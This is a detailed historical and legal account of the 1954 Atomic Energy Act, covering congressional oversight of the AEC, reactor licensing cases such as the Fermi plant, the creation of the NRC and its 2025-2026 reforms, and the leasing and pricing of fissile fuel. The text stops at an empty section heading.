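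Most members of Congress had no practical way to check what the AEC was doing with secret programs. The Joint Committee could use subpoenas, hire its own experts and borrow staff from the executive branch. It could also classify its own documents and, under the Act, permit members and employees to carry firearms on official duty. Its staff was small for the job, with eleven people listed in 1974, including two technical consultants and a consultant from the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending.

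Several of the AEC's decisions could not take effect until they had lain before the committee for a set time. Congress added to these waiting periods over the years, and by 1974 they included the following:

| Proposed action | Days before it could take effect |
|---|---|
| Adding a substance to the class of special nuclear material (section 51) | 30 |
| Adding a substance to the class of source material (section 61) | 30 |
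| Civil agreement for cooperation with another nation (section 123) | 30 |
| Long-term contract to buy electricity (section 164) | 30 |
| New arrangement in the AEC's program of cooperative demonstration reactors | 45 |
| Guaranteed price for plutonium produced by licensees (section 58) | 45 |
| Terms for enriching uranium for licensees and foreign governments (section 161) | 45 |
| Agreement with a military ally on defense uses (section 123) | 60 |

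Only days when Congress was in session counted toward the waiting period. Sections 51 and 61 controlled how far the federal monopoly extended. If the AEC classified a new substance as special nuclear material under section 51, the government would own all of it in the country. A new source material under section 61 would come under the licensing rules for uranium and thorium. The President also had to agree to any addition under section 51.

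During most of these waiting periods, the committee could only hold a hearing, complain or ask Congress to pass a law. But an agency that needed the committee's support for its next bill had good reason to take an objection seriously. The exception was a defense agreement, which both houses together could block by resolution. The committee could also waive many of the waiting periods, and often did to save time.

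The Dixon-Yates contract was the first hard test of the committee's oversight. Anderson had lost the vote on his amendment, but section 164 of the final Act still required the AEC to submit new power contracts to the committee for 30 days. The AEC signed the contract in November 1954, when Congress was not in session and the Democrats had just won control of both houses for the following year. Without a waiver, the 30 days would have run in 1955 under a hostile majority. The Republicans, who still controlled the committee, voted to waive the period.

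In January 1955 the new Democratic majority voted to withdraw the waiver. The vote probably had no legal effect, since the contract was already in force. Dixon-Yates ended because Memphis decided to build its own power station, which removed the need for the plant. Eisenhower canceled the contract in July. By then the Senate had also learned that a banker who advised the Budget Bureau on the deal worked for the firm arranging its financing. In 1961 the Supreme Court refused to enforce the contract because of his conflict of interest.

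The episode reflects poorly on the waiting periods. They gave the committee an opportunity to examine an important contract, but its members first gave it up and then tried to take it back, splitting along party lines both times.

### Control of the AEC's budget

The 1954 Act gave the Joint Committee more control over the AEC's spending. Congress funds agencies in two steps, authorizing a program in one law and appropriating the money in another. The 1946 Act had authorized whatever sums the AEC might need, so the committee had no regular part in the agency's budget. Section 261 of the new Act ended this open-ended authorization for land, buildings and plants, and the AEC now had to go to the committee whenever it wanted to build something.

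Members soon used these bills to argue about what the AEC should build. In June 1955 Hickenlooper, now in the minority, tried to add money for the atomic-powered merchant ship that Eisenhower wanted. He lost 42 to 41, according to Voteview's *84th Congress > Senate > Vote 63*.

In 1963 Congress extended the requirement to the whole AEC budget, including operating costs. The committee could then review every program each year, from weapons to biological research, and recommend how much to allow. The bill for fiscal 1974 also limited what the AEC could spend on a project if the cost rose above its estimate. Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 206* records that the bill passed the Senate by 74 votes to 2. The margin was probably evidence of both thorough preparation and senators' willingness to leave the subject to the specialists.

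### Expert oversight or advocacy

Other members of Congress admired the committee and wanted to create others like it. Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana cited it as a model when he proposed a joint committee to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to the CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. Decades later, the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, made a similar recommendation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), the Senate left the idea out when it reorganized its committees that October, and neither of the main intelligence bills then before Congress included it.

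Secret programs are hard for a legislature to supervise because most members cannot learn enough to ask useful questions. The Joint Committee was better equipped because it had a permanent staff, access to secrets and members who served for many years. No other committee in either house shared its authority to write atomic legislation.

Its inspection of American nuclear weapons in Europe is good evidence for this view. Late in 1960 a group of members and advisers visited NATO bases where allied aircraft stood ready with American bombs. The law required the weapons to remain in American custody, but at some bases this meant little more than a single American sentry near the plane. Holifield reported the problem to President John Kennedy early in 1961 and urged better controls. In 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without a code.

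The Joint Committee was better placed than any other committee of Congress to find this weakness, which the armed forces had not been eager to publicize. Its members knew what to look for and had the standing to take the matter to the President. But they had no program of their own to defend when they checked the military's custody of weapons, whereas they had helped to create civilian atomic power and wanted it to grow.

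In its own 1974 account, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy said its functions included proposing new policies as well as overseeing the AEC. It listed programs that it had "expedited and supported", including the hydrogen bomb, the nuclear navy, an expanded atomic power program and the breeder reactor. The committee had therefore pressed the AEC to take on much of the work that the committee later had to judge. It had also merged its radiation subcommittee, set up in 1957, into its research and development subcommittee, so the same members studied the technology's hazards and the reactors' progress.

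The committee's membership gave it further reasons to be friendly to the AEC. In 1974, seven of its eighteen members came from five states with AEC sites: Washington (Hanford), New Mexico (Los Alamos), Tennessee (Oak Ridge), Idaho (the reactor testing station) and Nevada (the main bomb-testing site). These members knew and cared about the subject, which made them useful overseers, but many of their voters depended on the AEC for work.

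The dispute over Hanford suggests that the committee was not quite the industry protector that critics of nuclear power, including the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, considered it to be by the early 1970s. The AEC was building a new plutonium reactor at Hanford, and the committee wanted to use its waste heat to generate electricity for a region where public agencies supplied much of the power. Section 44 allowed this because the electricity would come from a production plant. Private utilities and the coal industry fought the plan. In July 1961 Hickenlooper moved to delete the $95 million for the generating plant from the committee's bill, and the Senate refused by 54 votes to 36, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > Senate > Vote 97*. The House would not approve the money, and Congress settled the matter in 1962 by letting a group of public utilities in Washington State build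 the plant at their own expense.

The committee's majority wanted more atomic power and did not much mind who owned it. It did not side with the private utilities at Hanford, and in 1954 it supported keeping fissile material in public hands, against industry's advice. Both positions fit this reading better than the critics' view that the committee simply served private utilities.

Because the Joint Committee wanted more reactors, whether public or private, it was unlikely to ask whether the AEC was compromising safety by licensing them too readily. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency was not doing the environmental reviews that the law required, and new plants faced delays. The Joint Committee responded with a law, passed in 1972, that let the AEC issue temporary operating licenses before the full review was complete. The law was limited in time, and electricity shortages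 in parts of the country were an argument for it, but the committee's first concern was to get the plants running.

### The end of the committee, 1974 to 1977

The arrangement depended on other members of Congress being content to leave atomic energy to the specialists, and by 1974 many were not. Reactors were going up in dozens of districts, and people living nearby wanted answers from their own representatives. That fall Congress passed a bill to make nuclear information available to its other committees and members. It amended section 202 of the 1954 Act, which had given the Joint Committee its special right to information. The Atomic Energy Commission, then in its last months, told the White House it had no objection, and President Gerald Ford signed the bill.

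The committee was also losing its senior members. Holifield left the House at the end of 1974 after 28 years on the committee, and Senators John Pastore of Rhode Island and Stuart Symington of Missouri left at the end of 1976. By then Congress had abolished the AEC, which the committee was created to supervise, and divided its work between two new agencies.

In December 1976 House Democrats agreed to take away the Joint Committee's power over legislation, after a campaign led by Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York. The House changed its rules the following month. Its Armed Services Committee took military atomic energy, the Interior Committee took regulation of the civilian industry, and other committees took research and exports. The Senate made a similar change in February. The Joint Committee could still hold hearings, but it could no longer send a bill to either house. Congress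 abolished it by law in September 1977.

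## Licenses for private reactors

The licensing rules that George Norris borrowed from broadcasting law are in two chapters of the 1954 Act. Chapter 10 (sections 101 to 110) covers who may hold a license and on what conditions. Chapter 16 (sections 181 to 189) covers the procedure, from application to judicial review.

Under section 101, nobody in the United States could make, own, transfer, import or export a production or utilization facility without a license from the AEC. Congress let the AEC define by rule which equipment this covered, including important parts specially designed for a reactor. For such parts the AEC could issue a general license, which covers a whole class of activity without individual applications. Companies that built or ran plants for the AEC under contract needed no license. General Electric could therefore keep operating Hanford on its old terms, but it needed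 a license for any reactor of its own. Each person who operated the controls of a licensed reactor also needed an operator's license.

### Commercial and research licenses

Section 103 provided for commercial licenses, but the AEC could not issue one until it had made a written finding under section 102 that the type of facility had been "sufficiently developed to be of practical value for industrial or commercial purposes". Congress dropped the 1946 Act's requirements for a report to the President and a 90-day wait, so the timing now depended on the five commissioners.

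After the finding, the AEC had to issue nonexclusive licenses to applicants who met certain conditions. The project had to serve a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it would use. The applicant had to agree to follow the AEC's safety standards and be equipped to do so. It also had to give the AEC whatever technical information the agency needed for security and safety, which the AEC could use only for those purposes. This limit protected companies that feared their data would reach competitors through the government.

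A commercial license ran for up to forty years, and the AEC could renew it. The AEC could not license any company it had reason to believe was owned, controlled or dominated by foreigners. It also had to refuse any license it considered "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety.

Section 104 allowed the AEC to license reactors without a finding of practical value. These licenses covered reactors for medical therapy (104a), reactors meant to demonstrate commercial usefulness (104b), and other research reactors, such as those at universities (104c). For demonstration reactors, the AEC was to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation that would let it meet its duties on security and safety. Section 182 required "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" from every operating reactor, so this rule did not lower the safety standard. However,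 it discouraged the AEC from adding requirements of uncertain value, and many requirements for a new technology could be of that kind.

For a power station, the two licenses differed as follows before 1970:

| | Commercial license (section 103) | Demonstration license (section 104b) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of practical value | Required first | Not required |
| Longest term | 40 years, renewable | None stated |
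| Antitrust advice from the Attorney General | Generally required | Not required |
| Direct notice to nearby utilities and public bodies | Required | Not required |
| Preference between applicants | High-cost power areas; public and cooperative bodies | Work likely to lead to major advances |

The antitrust provision was weaker than the AEC's duty under the 1946 Act to refuse or restrict licenses that might foster a monopoly. Under section 105 of the new Act, the AEC only had to notify the Attorney General of a proposed commercial license. He had up to 90 days to advise whether the license would conflict with the antitrust laws. The AEC published his advice but did not have to follow it. If a court later found that a licensee had broken those laws, the AEC could suspend or revoke the license.

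Sterling Cole, the Joint Committee's chairman, had wanted the change. He argued that the AEC's job was to run the government's atomic program and that policing monopolies was another agency's job, according to *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969), a D.C. Circuit ruling on the antitrust question. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price, the committee's dissenters, called it a mistake to relieve the AEC of this duty. They had a point, because the Justice Department could sue a monopolist but could not decide who received a reactor license.

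### What the government could take back

The government kept some control over private reactors after licensing them. The terms of a license, even one issued for forty years, changed whenever Congress amended the Act or the AEC amended its rules. The holder could not transfer the license without the AEC's written consent. A company could mortgage its reactor, also with consent, but its creditors could enforce their rights only under rules the AEC set for safety and security. The government also kept title to the fuel.

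Section 108 let the AEC suspend licenses if Congress declared a war or national emergency and defense and security required it. The agency could also take back fissile material, order a plant to operate, or operate it itself. Under section 186, it could revoke a license for false statements, rule violations, or any condition that would have justified refusing the original license. In cases of extreme importance to defense or safety, it could seize material or run the plant before following the usual legal procedures.

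The government had to compensate owners for such seizures. If an owner rejected the AEC's figure, the government paid 75 percent of it and the owner could sue for more. Congress had given up public ownership of reactors but kept most of the powers it would need in a crisis.

### Two permissions for one reactor

An applicant first submitted a sworn written application describing its technical and financial qualifications. An application to operate a reactor also had to describe the plant, its location, and the amount and source of its fissile material. If the application was acceptable, section 185 required the AEC to grant a construction permit stating the earliest and latest completion dates. The company then built the reactor and updated its application. Before issuing an operating license, the AEC had to find that the finished plant would comply with the Act and the agency's rules.

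Anyone whose interest a license might affect could request a hearing under section 189, take part in it, and challenge the final decision in court. When a case involved secret information, the AEC had to devise a parallel procedure that protected the secrets while preserving as many of the parties' rights as possible.

This sequence was weak because a company would spend most of its money between the two permissions. Congress had not stated clearly how sure the AEC had to be about safety before allowing construction. The first contested reactor license tested this point.

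### The Fermi plant

On January 7, 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC) applied to build the Enrico Fermi plant at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. PRDC was a successor to the Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison study group and shared its interest in breeder reactors. The proposed reactor would produce about 1.2 times as much fissile material as it consumed and generate 100,000 kilowatts of electricity. It would stand about 35 miles from the center of Detroit and 30 miles from the center of Toledo.

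The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961) gives the history of the application. The design had two control rods and eight safety rods that would drop into the reactor automatically if its power rose dangerously. The steel building around the reactor could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, a larger one than any expert witness in the case thought at all likely. Yet the Court called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's panel of outside safety experts, "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's safety.

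The AEC granted a provisional construction permit anyway on August 4, 1956, without a public hearing, which the law did not yet require. It had also not published its advisers' report, and Clinton Anderson, by then chairman of the Joint Committee, objected strongly to the secrecy. In 1957 Congress gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports public, and required hearings on power reactors.

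Three unions, including the United Automobile Workers, asked the AEC at the end of August to let them oppose the permit. They argued that the plant would endanger their members' health, safety and property, according to *Atomic Energy Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review. Hearings ran from January to August 1957, and the AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959.

The AEC based its decision on the distinction its rules made between construction and operation. A construction permit required reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk, while an operating license required such assurance about the final design. The commissioners acknowledged that they could not yet make the finding needed for operation. They expected further research to resolve the remaining questions before the plant started, but they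 warned PRDC that it might never receive an operating license.

In June 1960 a divided appeals court set the permit aside. It held that the AEC had to be as certain about safety before construction as before operation, and that it needed "compelling reasons" to allow a reactor near a large city. The Supreme Court reversed this ruling by seven votes to two on June 12, 1961.

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the step-by-step procedure in section 185, which lists conditions for the operating license beyond completing the plant. He thought it sensible to postpone the final judgment because the technology was changing quickly, and engineers might solve a problem during construction. The AEC had used the same procedure for all nine of its provisional permits for developmental power reactors. The Joint Committee had known about it for years without asking for a change.

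The bill's history also supported the AEC's position. In 1954 industry witnesses had complained that a company could spend heavily on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it. They included a representative of the Dow and Detroit Edison group and Edgar Dixon, of the Dixon-Yates contract. Congress left the provision unchanged. Brennan wrote that PRDC had accepted the risk "with its eyes open".

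The unions were more worried that the AEC would be unable to ignore the money already spent. Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same concern in 1954, but withdrew an amendment on construction permits after Senator Bourke Hickenlooper assured him that a permit and a license were equivalent. The majority read this exchange as concerning only notice and hearings. Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought it settled the case for the unions. He wrote in dissent that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side, and that "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

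Brennan's reading fits the text of section 185 better, but Douglas was more realistic about how agencies behave. Both the government and PRDC conceded that the AEC could not lawfully consider the company's investment when it ruled on the operating license. That rule is hard to enforce, because commissioners can be influenced by an investment they never mention.

The AEC allowed the plant to start in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The metal came from a safety feature the designers added late, so a stricter review before construction would probably not have found the fault. The accident is poor evidence for the unions' legal position, although it supports their concern about putting an experimental reactor between two cities.

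### Commercial power stations with research licenses

Fermi was a real experiment, so a demonstration license suited it. The AEC licensed every other private power reactor of the period under section 104b as well, because it had never made a finding of practical value. By the mid-1960s this was hard to reconcile with utilities' orders for large reactors of a familiar type, cooled by ordinary water, to supply their customers.

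The AEC decided in January 1966 that the finding was still premature. Its test was whether nuclear plants could compete economically with conventional ones. The reactors then running produced about 200 megawatts or less, and the utilities were ordering much larger ones. The agency argued that nobody would have reliable figures for what the larger reactors cost to build and run until some of them had operated.

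That November, Duke Power applied for a demonstration license for three reactors in Oconee County, South Carolina. Eleven North Carolina cities that bought electricity from Duke wanted a share of the project. State law prevented them from owning part of a plant outside their service areas, so they formed a company, Piedmont Cities Power Supply, to hold the share. They argued that Duke's reactors were commercial plants that needed section 103 licenses, and that shutting the cities out violated the spirit of the antitrust laws. Municipal utilities in Massachusetts brought a similar case against Vermont Yankee, a reactor company formed by ten New England utilities.

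The AEC let the North Carolina cities argue about the type of license but refused to consider competition in either case. Duke and Vermont Yankee both began building as soon as they had their permits.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the AEC in 1969. The judges deferred to the agency's expertise and noted that several large New York utilities had just put $170 million into an oil-fired plant, which suggested that they too doubted nuclear costs. The court also found support in the 1954 debates, in which Cole had told the House that a reactor type would qualify only after someone had shown that it could compete economically. Section 105 required the Attorney General's antitrust advice only on section 103 licenses. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers joined the AEC's side of the case, so the agency was not reading the law this way just to avoid an unwelcome duty.

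The AEC's caution about cost was reasonable, because nuclear plants were already becoming more expensive and taking longer to build, and some utilities had gone back to coal and oil. But under the economic test, a finding of practical value required evidence that only large operating plants could provide. By the time they did, the utilities that built them would already own the industry's first generation of plants, and the Attorney General's advice on competition would come too late to influence the decisions it was meant to inform.

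Attorney General Herbert Brownell had taken competition in atomic energy seriously from early on, devoting a January 1957 speech to it instead of his usual review of general antitrust policy (Department of Justice, 1957). His successors had no commercial reactor licenses to advise on for another 13 years. The delay also worked against supporters of public power, because the preference for public bodies and cooperatives and the duty to notify nearby utilities applied only to commercial licenses.

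According to the D.C. Circuit, the AEC had told Congress that the traditional reasons for having two kinds of license were no longer realistic, partly because nuclear fuel had turned out to be fairly plentiful. Congress had not changed the law in response.

### The 1970 amendments

*Public Law 91-560* (1970) abolished the finding of practical value. From December 19, 1970, new commercial reactors needed section 103 licenses. Plants that already had permission under section 104b remained under that section, as did reactors in the AEC's cooperative demonstration program. Some power stations therefore ran for decades as ordinary commercial plants with licenses under the research section. Florida Power & Light's Turkey Point reactors received their construction permits under that section, according to a 1979 appeals court opinion published by Justia.

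Congress also strengthened the antitrust review. The Attorney General now had up to 180 days to give advice, and the AEC had to decide for itself whether a license would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws". If it would, the AEC had to weigh other factors, such as the area's need for electricity, and could then refuse the license or attach conditions. The review took place before construction, when conditions could still affect who owned the plant. The AEC would repeat it at the operating stage only if the company's activities had changed significantly.

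The law allowed people who had raised antitrust objections to earlier section 104b permits to request a review when the plant's owner applied to operate it. The cities and municipal utilities that had lost in court in 1969 thus got much of what they had asked for, though only after construction had begun.

Under the stronger review, for example, federal regulators in the early 1980s required Alabama Power to offer a rural cooperative a share of its Farley plant. In 2005 Congress ended the review for new applications. It also changed when the forty-year license term begins. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the term now runs from the authorization to begin operating, so slow construction no longer uses up part of it.

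### One agency to promote and regulate

The commissioners who decided whether a reactor was safe also had a legal duty to help the industry grow. Section 3 of the Act committed the AEC to encouraging "maximum scientific and industrial progress" and widespread participation in atomic energy, as far as security and safety allowed. Section 25 placed the divisions that developed civilian uses in the same agency as a new Inspection Division, and both reported to the five commissioners. The Inspection Division checked whether licensees, contractors and the AEC's own employees were obeying the rules.

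Congress did not explain this arrangement in the Act, and it was largely carried over from earlier policy. The State Department's 1946 plan, on which the first Act drew, had deliberately combined development and control because inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind the people they inspected. The combination caused less difficulty before 1954, when there was no private industry to promote.

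There was a practical case in 1954 for keeping regulation within the AEC. Nearly everyone in the country who understood reactor hazards worked for the AEC or its contractors, and much of the relevant information was secret. A separate regulator would have had to recruit from the AEC or depend on its advice, and with only a few reactors planned, it would have had little to do. These arguments were strong for the first few years but weakened as utilities ordered more reactors.

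Critics saw the Fermi case as an example of what could go wrong. The AEC wanted breeder reactors and private investment, and PRDC offered both. The agency issued the permit despite its safety advisers' doubts and kept their report from the public. The commissioners may have honestly judged that the remaining problems were solvable, but outsiders could not tell whether that judgment was based on engineering or on enthusiasm for the project.

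In 1961 the AEC partly separated regulation from development by creating a director of regulation who reported directly to the commissioners instead of to the general manager, who ran the development programs. This gave the safety staff more independence but left the final decisions with the same commissioners.

The AEC also took a narrow view of what it had to regulate. It refused to consider the heated water that Vermont Yankee would release into the Connecticut River because it believed the law limited it to radiation hazards and national security. In 1969 another appeals court upheld this position "with regret", as the D.C. Circuit noted in the Statesville case. Congress was partly responsible because it had written the limits. The AEC kept to them until the environmental ruling of 1971.

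By then the AEC's technical judgment was also in question. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from its own laboratories testified that they lacked confidence in the calculations for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop fuel from melting if a reactor loses its coolant. Their testimony damaged the agency because the strongest argument for letting it both promote and regulate nuclear power had been that the developers knew best what was safe.

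Congress divided the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. The five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975. The Energy Research and Development Administration took the laboratories, reactor development and weapons production, and passed them to the new Department of Energy in 1977. Concern about safety was one motive for the split. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, President Richard Nixon also wanted a single agency for research on all kinds of energy, and reactor regulation did not fit in such an agency.

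The NRC inherited the AEC's licensing staff, its rules and the procedures of chapter 16, so the process changed gradually for applicants. The main difference was that the new commissioners were not responsible for the success of a reactor program.

### Reactor licensing in 2025 and 2026

The two-step license survived the split, but opponents still thought completed plants were too hard to stop, and utilities still feared they might pay for a reactor and then wait years to run it. In 1989 the NRC offered an alternative, the combined license, under which it settles most safety questions before construction and authorizes operation once the owner shows that it built the plant as approved. This came close to what the unions had wanted in the Fermi case, though the NRC adopted it largely to reassure investors.

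The licensing framework in place since 1989 has produced few reactors. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, of only two nuclear plants approved under it. Two is more accurately the number of reactors finished under combined licenses, both at the Vogtle station in Georgia. The NRC approved several others that utilities never completed, and slow licensing cannot explain why companies that had licenses did not build.

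Congress nevertheless concluded that the NRC was too cautious. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced some licensing fees and created prizes for new reactor technology. It also required the NRC to add language to its mission statement saying that regulation should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. This wording resembles the "minimum amount" of regulation in section 104. The new mission statement gives the NRC some responsibility for the industry's growth, though it does not make the agency a developer of reactors.

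On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump went further and signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power along with safety. He also called for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, proposed rules were due within nine months and final rules within 18, by November 2026.

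Work on the first large change began in 2019, when Congress told the NRC to develop a licensing process for newer designs. On March 25, 2026, the NRC approved rules known as Part 53, which applicants may use instead of the older procedures. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the older rules are mostly prescriptive, while Part 53 lets applicants propose their own measures of risk and show how their design meets them. Applicants do this by estimating how likely various accidents are and what each would cause. This approach suits reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, because many of the old requirements make little sense for them. It also makes a safety case depend more on calculations about reactors with little operating history.

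Since May 26, 2026, applicants have also been able to rely on general findings for many environmental questions if their reactor and site fall within set limits. According to The National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026), the NRC treats 100 of 119 issues this way. Another 17 always need a study of the particular project.

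Another 2026 rule concerns the boundary that Congress drew in 1974. It lets companies support a commercial application with the results of safety reviews that the Department of Energy or the military conducted for demonstration reactors. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would let companies bypass independent civilian oversight, especially where the underlying data are classified. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety standards had not changed.

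Reusing good test data is sensible, and the NRC's assurance is legally clear. To uphold it in practice, the NRC needs enough experienced staff to question another agency's conclusions. It has been losing staff faster than normal, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time positions. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were the most senior and would "be replaced by interns and fellows".

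Other parts of the overhaul were still proposals in the second half of 2026. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reported a 553-page proposal on reactor licensing in July. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues final rule on ACRS reform* (2026) describes another proposal, announced in September, that would also change the rules for overseeing and dismantling plants.

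The hearings that began with section 189 now have deadlines. Under a rule published on November 3, 2026, contested cases follow one of three tracks according to their complexity. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that applications to build or operate commercial reactors generally go on the slowest track, which usually matches an 18-month review. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, which would have made it harder for local groups to take part.

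On November 17 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts about the Fermi plant the AEC had overridden in 1956. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. It will also lose its right to recommend new rules and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17, 2026.

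## Fissile material: leased first, sold later

In 1954 a power company with a reactor license could own its plant but not the uranium in the reactor core. Congress declared in section 2 of the Act that federal title to all special nuclear material was "essential to the common defense and security". The company leased its fuel from the AEC and paid for what it used up. It also received payment for the plutonium its reactor made, which belonged to the government from the moment it formed. Buck nevertheless considers that the Act gave private nuclear power its essential conditions, because companies could own reactors, obtain licenses on liberal terms and see more of the technical data.

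### Title, quantity and possession

Section 41 kept the AEC's exclusive ownership of production facilities but exempted plants that the AEC had licensed. The exemption removed the 1946 Act's obstacle to private power reactors. It would also have allowed a private enrichment plant, but no company opened one for more than half a century, partly because the process was secret and partly because the government's three plants could at first supply far more enriched uranium than civilian reactors needed.

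The President still decided each year how much fissile material the AEC would produce, and under section 41 he also had to state how much the agency could distribute, so civilian reactors drew on a fixed allowance. In February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium 235 for users in the United States. In its *Twenty-second Semiannual Report*, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) explains that licenses had taken up about 17,000 kilograms by the summer of 1957, though few of the reactors were running. Each allocation had to cover the reactor's first load of fuel, everything it would burn during its license, and the uranium tied up in manufacture, cooling and reprocessing. On July 3, 1957, Eisenhower added another 30,000 kilograms.

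The AEC measured the allowance by its effect on the output of highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. A kilogram of uranium 235 takes less work to produce in low-enriched fuel than in weapons material. The 100,000 kilograms that Eisenhower had by then set aside for home and foreign use was therefore enough for about 155,000 kilograms of uranium 235 in fuel enriched to 2 percent. Each year the President was deciding how much enrichment capacity the country could spare from weapons. Congress dropped the President's limits on domestic distribution in 1967, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Special Nuclear Material* subchapter.

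Section 52 gave the United States title to all fissile material in the country, "now or hereafter produced". If the AEC classed a new substance as special nuclear material, the government had to compensate anyone who owned it. A company that lawfully made plutonium in its own reactor received a "fair price" for producing it.

Section 53 let the AEC license companies to possess material they could not own. A licensee had no rights in the fuel beyond those in the license and could not transfer it without permission. It had to follow the AEC's safety rules, return the fuel if the agency recalled it in an emergency, and protect the government against claims for any damage the fuel caused. The AEC could distribute material only on terms under which "no user will be permitted to construct an atomic weapon".

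That last condition was looser than the rule it replaced. In 1946 Congress had limited private holdings to amounts too small for a weapon, which would have ruled out most power reactors, since the core of even a modest one could hold several hundred kilograms of uranium 235. From 1954 companies could hold enough for a weapon, so the AEC had to control what they did with it. This was fairly safe for uranium, because fuel enriched to a few percent cannot explode like a bomb and only the government had plants to enrich it further. Plutonium was the greater risk, since a company with a chemical plant could separate it from used fuel.

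### Charges for fuel and payments for plutonium

Congress required the AEC to charge holders of commercial licenses both for the use of fuel and for the fuel they consumed. The charge for use was optional for holders of demonstration and research licenses. Every private power reactor licensed before the end of 1970 had a demonstration license, so the AEC could subsidize these reactors by waiving the charge for use.

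The AEC based its charges on a price list that Eisenhower and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss announced on November 18, 1956. The list appears in the AEC's *Twenty-first Semiannual Report* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1957). A kilogram of uranium cost $75.75 at 1 percent enrichment, $220 at 2 percent, $375.50 at 3 percent, and $15,361 at 90 percent, which is weapons grade. A reactor owner paid a yearly charge on the value of the fuel it held, much like interest. The fuel was worth less when the owner returned it, because it contained less uranium 235, and the owner paid the difference.

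In setting the price it paid for plutonium under Section 56, the AEC had to consider the material's value for the government's intended use, and could give production cost whatever weight seemed fair. All licensed producers of the same material received the same price, which the AEC could guarantee for up to seven years.

The first guaranteed prices, which ran from July 1955, were secret. This was awkward for utilities, which had to disclose their expected income to state regulators and investors. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) replaced them with public prices of $30 to $45 a gram for plutonium delivered up to the middle of 1962, and $30 for the following year. The AEC estimated that plutonium was worth only $12 a gram as reactor fuel.

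Most of the price therefore reflected the value of plutonium for weapons. The AEC set the price within the range according to the share of plutonium 240, an isotope that builds up the longer fuel stays in a reactor. Plutonium 240 releases neutrons spontaneously, which makes a bomb harder to design. The AEC offered foreign reactor owners only the $12 fuel value and promised to use their plutonium for peaceful purposes. In 1953 the agency had told Congress that it wanted power plants that did not depend on government plutonium purchases, but four years later it was paying American owners at least two and a half times the fuel value of their plutonium.

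### One year's fuel account

The owner's yearly bill for leased fuel can be written as a formula:

**Net fuel charge = (use rate × value of fuel held) + fall in value of fuel returned − payment for plutonium**

The example below applies the AEC's 1956 and 1957 prices to an imaginary plant with a reactor of about 100,000 kilowatts. The plant holds 20,000 kilograms of uranium at 3 percent enrichment and returns half of it each year at 2 percent. The returned fuel contains 50 kilograms of plutonium. These quantities and the use rate of 4 percent a year are assumptions, and the example ignores the small weight of uranium lost to fission.

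| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Use charge | 4% × 20,000 kg × $375.50 | $300,400 |
| Uranium consumed | 10,000 kg × ($375.50 − $220.00) | $1,555,000 |
| Plutonium payment | 50,000 g × $30 | −$1,500,000 |
| Net fuel charge | | $355,400 |

At the lowest guaranteed price, the AEC's payment for plutonium would cover nearly all the cost of the uranium the plant consumes. If the AEC paid only the fuel value of $12 a gram, the payment would fall to $600,000 and the net charge would rise to $1,255,400. For a plant generating 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, the fuel charge would rise from about 0.5 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour to 1.8 mills. The difference mattered because the AEC sold surplus electricity from a submarine reactor prototype in New York State for 3 mills.

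A reactor owner also had to pay a manufacturer to turn the uranium into fuel rods, and had to have the used rods reprocessed to recover the uranium and plutonium. No private company offered reprocessing in 1957, so the AEC agreed to do it for $15,300 a day, processing about a ton of fuel each day. That would have added roughly $160,000 to the cost in the example. Turning the plutonium into metal, at $1.50 a gram, would have added another $75,000.

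Leasing helped the owner because the government supplied the capital. In the example, the company did not have to raise about $7.5 million for uranium. But its fuel costs depended on prices that one agency set, and the payment for plutonium depended on military demand that might not last.

### Uranium before enrichment

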